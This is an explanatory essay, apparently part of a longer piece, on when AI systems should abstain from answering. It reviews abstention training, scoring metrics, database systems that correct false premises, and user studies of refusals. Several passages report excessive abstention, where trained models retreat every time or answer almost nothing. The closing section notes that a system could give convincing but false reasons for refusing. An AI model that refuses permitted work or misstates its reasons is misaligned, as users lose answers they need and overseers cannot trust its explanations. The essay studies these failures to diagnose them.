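Strengthening the components that favour abstaining reduced unwarranted answers from 30 to 20 percent of unanswerable questions, but raised unwarranted abstentions from 32 to 42 percent of answerable ones. A small classifier that took each component's contribution as a separate input raised the share of correct decisions from 69 to 81 percent. It cut unwarranted abstentions from 32 to 13 percent, but the published figures imply that unwarranted answers fell only from 30 to about 25 percent, so most of the gain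 came from answering more of the answerable questions.

### Changing the prompt

Users who cannot access a model's internals can still change its instructions. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a request for the model's confidence, a scoring scheme, and five principles, one of which was not to make assumptions without evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point, and abstaining earned 0.4, so a model should have answered only when it was more than 70 percent sure.

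Zong and colleagues then made the model guess whenever it had abstained, and counted the abstention as warranted if the guess was wrong. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The last column is the share of the model's right answers that it gave without being made to guess.

| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Right answers given at once |
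|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an answer | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| Allow "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 82% |

An instruction that allowed "I don't know" more than halved the number of questions the model answered correctly, and it made Llama 3 8B answer only 0.2 percent of questions. I-CALM avoided this excessive abstention, but for GPT-5 mini, abstaining when stated confidence fell below a threshold worked slightly better than I-CALM. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the quality of abstention by 28.7 percent on average over the best alternative. Most of that average improvement comes from Llama 3 8B, the oldest of the three models.

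GPT-5 mini also did not seem to calculate when the points favored abstaining. In a version without the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100. The model should then have answered only when it was more than 99 percent confident, but the error rate among its answers stayed at about 42 percent. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, the model should always have abstained, since a right answer earned only 1. It abstained more, but still gave 68 percent of its right answers at once. Stating a penalty is therefore an unreliable way to set a model's threshold for answering without further training.

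### Rewarding abstention in training

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared two ways to train for abstention. The first was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to a question and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to predict which of the model's answers were right, using 8,000 of those answers. The table shows results at thresholds of 65 and 85 percent on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The confidence filter is the untrained model's own check of its answers, adjusted for calibration.

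| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Errors among those | Average score, TriviaQA | Average score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence filter | 20% | 23% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Best form of reinforcement learning | 28% | 22% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Learned selector | 31% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector gave more answers and made fewer errors on TriviaQA, the source of its training questions. On NQ-Open it did worse than a system that never answered. The experiment included three changes to reinforcement learning, but the results varied too much between runs to show that any of the changes helped.

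According to the paper, if a model never abstains in its sampled replies, reinforcement learning compares only right answers with wrong ones, so the threshold makes no difference. With a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. With a threshold of 0.65, the scores are 0.35 and −0.65. The gap is 1 point in both cases. The model has to try abstaining before it can learn that abstaining sometimes scores better.

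Training can also teach a system to choose the safe option every time, as Arora and colleagues found when they gave 1 point for success, *c* points for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and nothing for an error. They first tried this in a maze where a program could reach a goal or retreat to a safe square. With *c* at 0.4, two standard training methods soon taught the program to retreat every time. With *c* at 0.1, one of those methods taught it to almost never retreat.

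Standard methods adjust a model in proportion to how much its average reward would improve. Once a model abstains 99.9 percent of the time, doubling its success rate from 0.05 to 0.1 percent barely changes the average, so training has almost nothing to work with. Arora and colleagues therefore replaced the average reward with

(1 − *c*) log *s* + *c* log(1 − *e*)

where *s* is the probability of success and *e* is the probability of error. Doubling *s* always adds the same amount to log *s*, however small *s* is, so a model that has nearly stopped trying still has a strong push towards success.

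They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using prompts that asked for different degrees of caution. On AIME, a difficult school competition, the model gave wrong answers to 79.1 percent of problems when told always to attempt an answer and 8.9 percent when told to be careful. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. This is a large improvement, but the model solved at most 21 percent of problems when it always attempted an answer, and so at most 18 percent when careful. At least a third of the answers it gave when careful were therefore wrong. With *c* at 0.8, a calibrated model following Chow's rule would answer only when more than 80 percent sure, and fewer than a fifth of its answers would be wrong.

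The new formula may be partly responsible. Suppose a model solves half of the problems it attempts of a certain kind and can't tell in advance which ones it will solve. With *c* at 0.8, Chow's rule is to abstain on all of them, but the formula's value is highest when the model attempts 40 percent. A developer who needs a strict limit on errors should measure the error rate among the answers rather than rely on *c*.

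Training a model to be cautious can increase its success rate. Arora and colleagues tested this in Minesweeper, a puzzle in which one wrong move ends the game. They compared training that rewarded only completed games with training that also gave partial credit for avoiding mines. With *c* at 0.5, completed games rose from 67 to 77 percent and errors fell from 17 to 6 percent.

### Abstaining too often

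As with tests of whether a model objects to false presuppositions, a fair test of abstention must also include questions the model should answer. If every question were unanswerable, a model that always abstained would get a perfect score. The results also depend heavily on how the test scores replies.

| Measure | Used by | Result for a system that always abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Kirichenko and colleagues | 100%, the best possible |
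| F1 | Kirichenko and colleagues, Arora and colleagues | 0.67 if half the questions call for abstention |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | Liu and colleagues | 0%, the worst possible |
| Share of answerable questions declined | Nguyen and colleagues | 100%, the worst possible |
| Abstention rate on wrong guesses minus the rate on right ones | Zong and colleagues | 0, no better than chance |
| Score with a penalty for errors | *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0 |

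Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because the models' precision was generally high. But precision, the share of abstentions that are warranted, depends on how many questions in the test call for abstention. Suppose a model abstains on 60 percent of the questions where it should and on 10 percent of the others. If half of all questions call for abstention, its precision is 86 percent. If 13 percent do, Wang and colleagues' estimate for false presuppositions in real conversations, its precision falls to 47 percent.

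Accuracy on answerable questions has a different weakness, because it counts an abstention and a wrong answer as equally bad. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a model's accuracy would not have changed if it had begun to abstain on solvable problems it used to get wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues count every abstention on an answerable question as a mistake, which is too harsh. A model that has never learned an obscure fact should abstain even if the fact is in an encyclopedia. Zong and colleagues' forced guess handles this case well because it tests what the model could have answered. It doesn't work for questions with no right answer, because every guess is wrong and so every abstention looks justified. A complete test would use forced guesses for the answerable questions and count abstentions separately for the unanswerable ones.

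### Ratings and estimates

None of these studies trains a model to withhold a rating or a rough estimate. Some of their questions ask for numbers, but the numbers are exact. AIME problems have one correct whole number, and the price of the appliance would follow from simple arithmetic if the problem gave the handling charge. Arora and colleagues come closest to training on probabilities with a method they used for comparison, in which a model states its confidence in its own answer and the reward includes a Brier score. This could help with the fourth check, but it still needs answers that a grader can mark right or wrong.

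Whether a model should abstain from giving an estimate depends on how close the estimate must be to count as correct. Suppose a model estimates that a congestion charge cut traffic by 12 percent, with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 5 points. The estimate has a 31 percent chance of being within 2 points of the true figure and a 95 percent chance of being within 10. If the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent confident of being correct, it should abstain when the limit is 2 points and answer when the limit is 10. Kalai and colleagues' penalty is also the same for an estimate that just misses the limit as for one that is wildly wrong, a simplification they acknowledge. A developer could avoid this by scoring estimates by squared error and giving abstentions a fixed penalty, as Cheng and colleagues do.

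Training and grading models to abstain is harder for ratings because the answer key may be wrong. If the key gives 8 for a charge that deserves 8 for traffic and 1 for air quality, training will teach the model to answer 8 rather than ask for clarification, which earns no credit. The key would need to list every reasonable rating, like the response sets that Guerdan and colleagues recommend, and give credit for asking which rating the person wants.

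What a model learns about abstaining on factual questions might carry over to other tasks, but the evidence is mixed. After training only on mathematics, Arora and colleagues' model scored 0.47 on AbstentionBench with a mildly cautious prompt and 0.68 with a very cautious one. The higher score is close to what a model would earn by always abstaining on a test split evenly between questions that call for abstention and questions that don't. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier made better decisions than the unaided models on two new sets of questions, but the selector trained on TriviaQA did worse on NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions, than if it had abstained every time. Ratings differ from trivia much more than one set of trivia differs from another, so a developer should test abstention directly on ratings, including some that have one correct value and some that have several.

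## What to say in place of the number

In the 1970s, people could type questions to a database in ordinary English, and some of the replies were correct but misleading. Kaplan, in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), imagines someone asking which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners. If no department sells knives, "none" is correct, but it supports the asker's false belief that some do, because a helpful speaker would have corrected that belief. Kaplan prefers the reply that no departments sell knives.

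A truthful "zero" can mislead in the same way. In another of Kaplan's examples, someone asks which students got an F in a computer science course in spring 1977, and the system returns an empty list. She asks whether anyone failed and is told "No", then asks how many passed and is told "Zero". She learns that the university didn't teach the course that spring only when she asks whether it did. Kaplan calls this *stonewalling*, which means giving narrow, precise replies that ignore what the person is trying to find out.

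A check for false presuppositions could miss this mistake. A presupposition follows from every direct answer to a question, and "zero people passed" doesn't imply that the course took place. Kaplan therefore uses a wider notion, the *presumption*, which follows from all of a question's direct answers or from all but one. One presumption of "How many Bloody Marys did Bill down at the banquet?" is that the banquet had hard liquor, because every answer except "zero" implies it. Someone who knew there was no liquor would already know that the answer was zero and have no reason to ask.

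Suppose someone asks how many drivers paid the congestion charge in March 2024 in a city that never had one. "Zero" is true, but she may conclude that every driver evaded the charge. A system that checks a question for false assumptions by filling in numbers should therefore leave out zero. If every other number would imply something false, in this case that the city had a charge, the system should correct that assumption, even if zero is correct.

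### Finding the part that came back empty

Kaplan built a system called CO-OP that corrected false presumptions in questions put to a real database of research projects and their sponsors. It treated a question such as "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" as a set of linked parts, here students, Fs, courses and linguistics. If the search found nothing, CO-OP searched again for each connected part, such as students who got Fs, or linguistics courses. It then reported the smallest part that had no matches, for example "I don't know of any linguistics courses." This also answers the original question, since nobody can get an F in a course that doesn't exist.

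The method required no special knowledge of universities and used the extra searches only when the first one failed. A language model has no such trigger, because it can produce a 7 for a nonexistent charge as easily as for a real one, whereas a database search for the effects of that charge returns nothing. A model with access to council records could copy CO-OP by searching for the charge itself whenever it finds no record of the effects.

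CO-OP's "I don't know of any" is also more cautious than "there aren't any". A missing entry is strong evidence that something doesn't exist if the database is complete, but much weaker evidence on the web. The models that Wang and colleagues tested often rejected true presuppositions, apparently because they couldn't verify them. A system that has failed to find a charge should say it found no record of one.

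A correction can also lead to a better question. When CO-OP found nothing in numerical methods that NASA Headquarters sponsored, it listed what Headquarters did sponsor. *Cooperative Answers in Database Systems*, by Gaasterland, Godfrey and colleagues, describes a later system that could also explain why some searches must fail. If someone asked for a person who was both a mother and a father, it could cite the database's rule that nobody is both male and female. The user would then know that waiting for new records was pointless. The system could also broaden a failed request. If it couldn't mail an invitation to an address, it could look up who lived there and find another way to contact them.

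### Choosing a reply

A system that shouldn't give the single number requested can respond in several other ways, some of which include different numbers.

| Reply | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the premise | The person stops relying on a mistake | The system may be wrong about the premise |
| Give a number that depends on a stated assumption | It helps anyone who can check the assumption | Readers may forget the "if" |
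| Give one number for each reading | The person can choose the one she needs | The list may omit the reading she had in mind |
| Give a range or a bound | It may be enough to settle a decision | Readers may take the ends as firm limits, as many did with the IPCC's sea level range |
| Ask for the missing fact | The answer can then be exact | She may not know the fact |
| Refer her to a better source | She may get an accurate number | The source may be slow, expensive or unavailable |
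| Say only "I don't know" | It is short and invents nothing | She can't tell what to do next |

Asking a question is best when the person knows the missing fact and there are too many possible answers to list. The owner of a dog on 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram can tell the system what the dog weighs. If a request has only three possible readings and the system can work out a number for each, giving all three saves the person from having to clarify. A bare "I don't know" is reasonable when the system can't tell why it lacks an answer, since a made-up reason would be worse than none.

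Here are possible replies to the request to rate a city's 2024 congestion charge from 0 to 10.

| Case | Model reply |
|---|---|
| A: no charge existed | "The council debated a congestion charge but dropped it, so there is nothing to rate. I can estimate what a charge might have done, based on similar cities." |
| B: "effective" has several meanings | "I'd give it 8 for cutting traffic, 5 for revenue and 1 for air quality. Which of these did you have in mind?" |
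| C: three days of counts | "Traffic very probably fell, but the city counted cars on only 3 days, and those counts fit any rating from about 2 to 9. Camera records from more days in 2024 would narrow that down." |
| D: the system is unreliable | "The data are good enough for a rating, but about half of my past ratings of this kind were off by three points or more. A traffic engineer could work it out in an afternoon." |

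The reply for case C leaves out that 2 to 9 is an 80 percent range and that it assumes the three days were typical. Those omissions are fine for a casual question, but a council preparing a report should hear both facts. In case D, if the council can't afford an engineer and would guess even less accurately than the system, the system should add its rating to the warning.

### Decisions after the system abstains

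Several experiments show that when a system abstains, people can make better or worse decisions than they would have made without the system. Developers often assume that the decisions will be just as good.

Ruggieri and Pugnana cite *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) in favour of hiding a system's prediction when it defers to a person. In that study, Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on all 80 photographs, but participants were told this about only some of them. They were right 58.4 percent of the time when they saw only the photograph and 61.9 percent when they also saw a message that the system had deferred. The researchers suggest that the message made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate more.

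Showing people the system's prediction along with the photograph lowered their overall accuracy by 1.8 percentage points compared with showing the photograph alone. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points when the prediction was right and fell by 8.7 when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen photographs so that the system was right on exactly half, but in the full data it was right on 57.7 percent of the photographs it deferred. At that rate, showing the prediction would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points, so the advantage of hiding it may be small in practice.

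Abstaining had a worse effect in a medical experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination. The AI system scored each condition separately. For one group of clinicians, it replaced scores that were likely to mislead with a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions with scores that were likely to mislead.

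| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. The overall drop from 62 to 55 percent could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatment was statistically significant. For these patients, missing a treatment may also do more harm than receiving one they don't need.

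Perhaps the clinicians took a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. They had ticked a box to confirm that a withheld score didn't mean this, but a missing pneumonia score beside a high heart failure score can still make pneumonia seem less likely. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to establish this difference, and the two groups also differed in age and profession.

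The same could happen with ratings. If a system gives a congestion charge an 8 for traffic and a 5 for revenue but leaves air quality blank, a reader may assume that the air didn't improve. Writing "not rated because the city has no air quality data" there would be safer, though Jabbour and colleagues didn't test a message that gave a reason.

### Trust in the answers that remain

Abstaining on some questions can also change how people treat a system's other answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions and an AI adviser. One group got advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would give advice only when it would help, and on two decisions it displayed "No advice available." The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommended option on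 the last two decisions, where both groups got advice.

People who rated their own financial skills highly switched in response to 38 percent of the recommendations if the AI had always given advice and 53 percent if it had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, the figure fell from 73 to 68 percent, which could be chance. The researchers think confident people find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgment, so a break leaves them more open to later advice.

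The AI abstained at random and all of its advice was sound, so better advice can't explain why the confident participants switched more often. If the advice had been poor, the same effect would have done harm. On the two decisions where one AI abstained, the other recommended a particular good option even if the person had already chosen an equally good one. Some of the difference may therefore come from the abstaining AI sparing people a pointless disagreement.

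People don't necessarily assume that a system that sometimes refuses is more careful when it does answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 people a mix of correct answers, false answers and refusals. Participants rated the answers from systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those from a system that never refused. They also rated the systems about equally overall.

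Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A model trained on user satisfaction may therefore learn to guess.

Giving a reason for a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. When 2 of the 18 replies were refusals, adding that the system had found too little information or conflicting information raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When 4 of the 18 were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

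These ratings don't show that an answer would have served people better. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI character made up answers to 52 percent of the unanswerable questions people asked it. People accepted more than half of these answers.

### Corrections, hedges and questions

People prefer a specific correction to a general refusal. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) showed five raters different replies to 100 questions with failed presuppositions, such as where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel. One reply said only that the question was unanswerable. Another added that the system could not verify that anyone sells these squirrels. The raters clearly preferred the second reply. They also preferred it to a similar reply whose stated reason was irrelevant (the squirrel's length), so they weren't just choosing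 the longer reply.

People can prefer a correction without believing it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measured belief in an experiment with 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese. Participants read AI replies to a student who had mentioned something false while asking for study resources, and rated the accuracy of the false statement before and after each reply. Among English and German speakers, only replies that explicitly called the statement false reliably changed their minds. Even after those replies, fewer than half of their ratings described the statement as inaccurate (47 percent in English and 44 percent in German). After indirect corrections, such as calling the statement an oversimplification, the figure was 29 percent in both languages.

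The length of the replies may be partly to blame. Replies to requests like these averaged about 47 lines, with the correction in only two or three of them. Participants also had to pick out search terms from each reply, so they had little reason to look for a correction. This suggests putting the correction, "the city never had a congestion charge", in the first sentence. Among Chinese speakers, however, only replies that combined praise or agreement with an indirect correction significantly changed beliefs, so the best wording may depend on the language or the group of readers.

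*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with an AI system more often, while expressing doubt about the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers. If readers need to be cautious about a rating, the system should therefore state its doubt about the rating as a whole.

People may check an answer less carefully if the AI system first asked them for a missing fact. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. For half of them, the AI system first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of every three final answers broke one of the stated requirements, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

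| | No questions asked | Two questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers fitted the preferences of people who had been asked about them. But these people also accepted more faulty answers. They were more likely to accept a faulty answer when the fault was in a part of the task the system had asked about (60 percent) than when it was elsewhere (43 percent). Being asked whether they wanted to install the lock themselves may have led people to assume that the system had got everything else about the installation right.

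Even after someone explains that by "effective" she means traffic, a system should show what its rating is based on. She can check an answer like "8 for traffic, based on a full year of counts," but if the system says only "8," she may assume that her clarification resolved every question about the rating.

### When software receives the gap

A person who reads "I can't rate this" can ask why, but a program may need a number to continue. Suppose a ministry asks an AI system to rate congestion charges in ten cities and uses a program to average the ratings. The system rates six of the charges 8, 8, 7, 7, 6 and 6, and withholds the other four ratings. One of those four cities never had a charge. The other three had charges but collected too little data, and later research shows that their charges deserved ratings of 2, 3 and 4.

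| What the program does with the four gaps | Average |
|---|---|
| Leaves them all out | 42/(10 − 4) = 42/6 = 7.0 |
| Fills each with the midpoint, 5 | 62/10 = 6.2 |
| Fills each with 0 | 42/10 = 4.2 |
| Leaves out the city without a charge and uses the later ratings for the rest | 51/9 = 5.7 |

If the ministry expands the scheme when the average score is at least 6, leaving out the missing scores or replacing them with 5 leads to the wrong decision. Replacing them with 0 leads to the right decision only by luck, because the resulting average is 1.5 points too low. Using 5, the midpoint, also distorts the ranking, even though it looks neutral, because it places a charge that deserves a 2 above one that earned a 4.

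Leaving out ratings does no harm if the unrated charges are similar to the others. Here they were worse, which could easily happen if cities with failing schemes also stop counting cars. Withholding their ratings can then change the average even if the charges themselves stay the same. If the system had rated all nine real charges correctly last year, the average would have been 5.7. If it withheld the three lowest ratings this year, the average would rise to 7.0, and a minister might announce that congestion charges were working better.

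Until the missing ratings are known, the program can calculate limits on the average. The three real charges must each deserve a rating between 0 and 10, so the average for the nine is between 42/9 and 72/9, or 4.7 and 8.0. The ministry can then see that it doesn't have enough ratings to determine whether the average is at least 6.

To do this, the program needs the reason each rating is missing. It should leave out the city that never had a charge but allow for any rating from 0 to 10 in the cities with too little data. A system that sends ratings to software should therefore leave the rating field empty when it withholds a rating, and put the reason in a separate field. If it sends only a sentence, a program that looks for the first number from 0 to 10 would read the "3 days" in the model reply for case C as a rating of 3.

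When a system abstains, another automatic system sometimes takes over. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) considers systems that rank or recommend things, which often fall back on a default ranking when they abstain. If a ministry's default is last year's ranking, withholding a rating leaves last year's position in place, and nobody may notice that the system's confidence was low. The developer should test how good the default is before deciding when the system should abstain.

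### Is withholding just evasion?

An AI system can avoid giving wrong numbers by never giving any, which might suit the company that sells it. Politicians similarly avoid awkward questions by saying that an issue is complex. "The effectiveness of a congestion charge depends on many factors" is true of every congestion charge, so someone asking about a particular one learns nothing from it. But giving a number can also be a way to evade a question, as Kaplan's "Zero" shows.

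To justify withholding a number, an AI system must give a reason specific enough for someone to check. For example, council records can confirm or refute the reason "The council dropped the plan." The reason "As an AI, I can't judge policies" is too vague, especially if the same system has just rated another city's charge.

The system should also say what would change its answer, such as more traffic counts in case C. Even in case A, a record showing that the city did have a charge would reopen the question. Sometimes no new information will help, as with the weight of the first loaf of bread, and the system should say so to save the person a search.

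A system could learn to give convincing reasons that aren't why it refused. In their experiment, Nahar and colleagues chose the reasons for the refusals themselves, and people were still more satisfied with the rare refusals that included one. Satisfaction therefore can't show whether a reason is genuine. A better check is to supply whatever the system said was missing. If it refuses to rate a charge on the grounds that "effective" is unclear, and still refuses after the person replies "I mean traffic", then either the stated reason was false or there was another that it should have mentioned. A developer can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the political party of the mayor who introduced the charge, and see whether the system gives a rating more often.

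A system that passes these tests may still abstain too often. Suppose it asks for a full year of traffic counts before it will give any rating. It has a specific reason and says what would help, but thirty days of counts might have been enough. To find out, the developer can make the system guess and compare its guesses with the true ratings, as Zong and colleagues did with factual questions.

If someone who has heard the reason still asks for a best guess, perhaps because she has to decide today, the system should usually give one and label it. In case B it could say "8, if you mean traffic", and in case C "6, but it could easily be 2 or 9". In case D it could give its rating along with its record of errors. In case A there is still no charge to rate, but the system can offer a rating for a similar city that had one.
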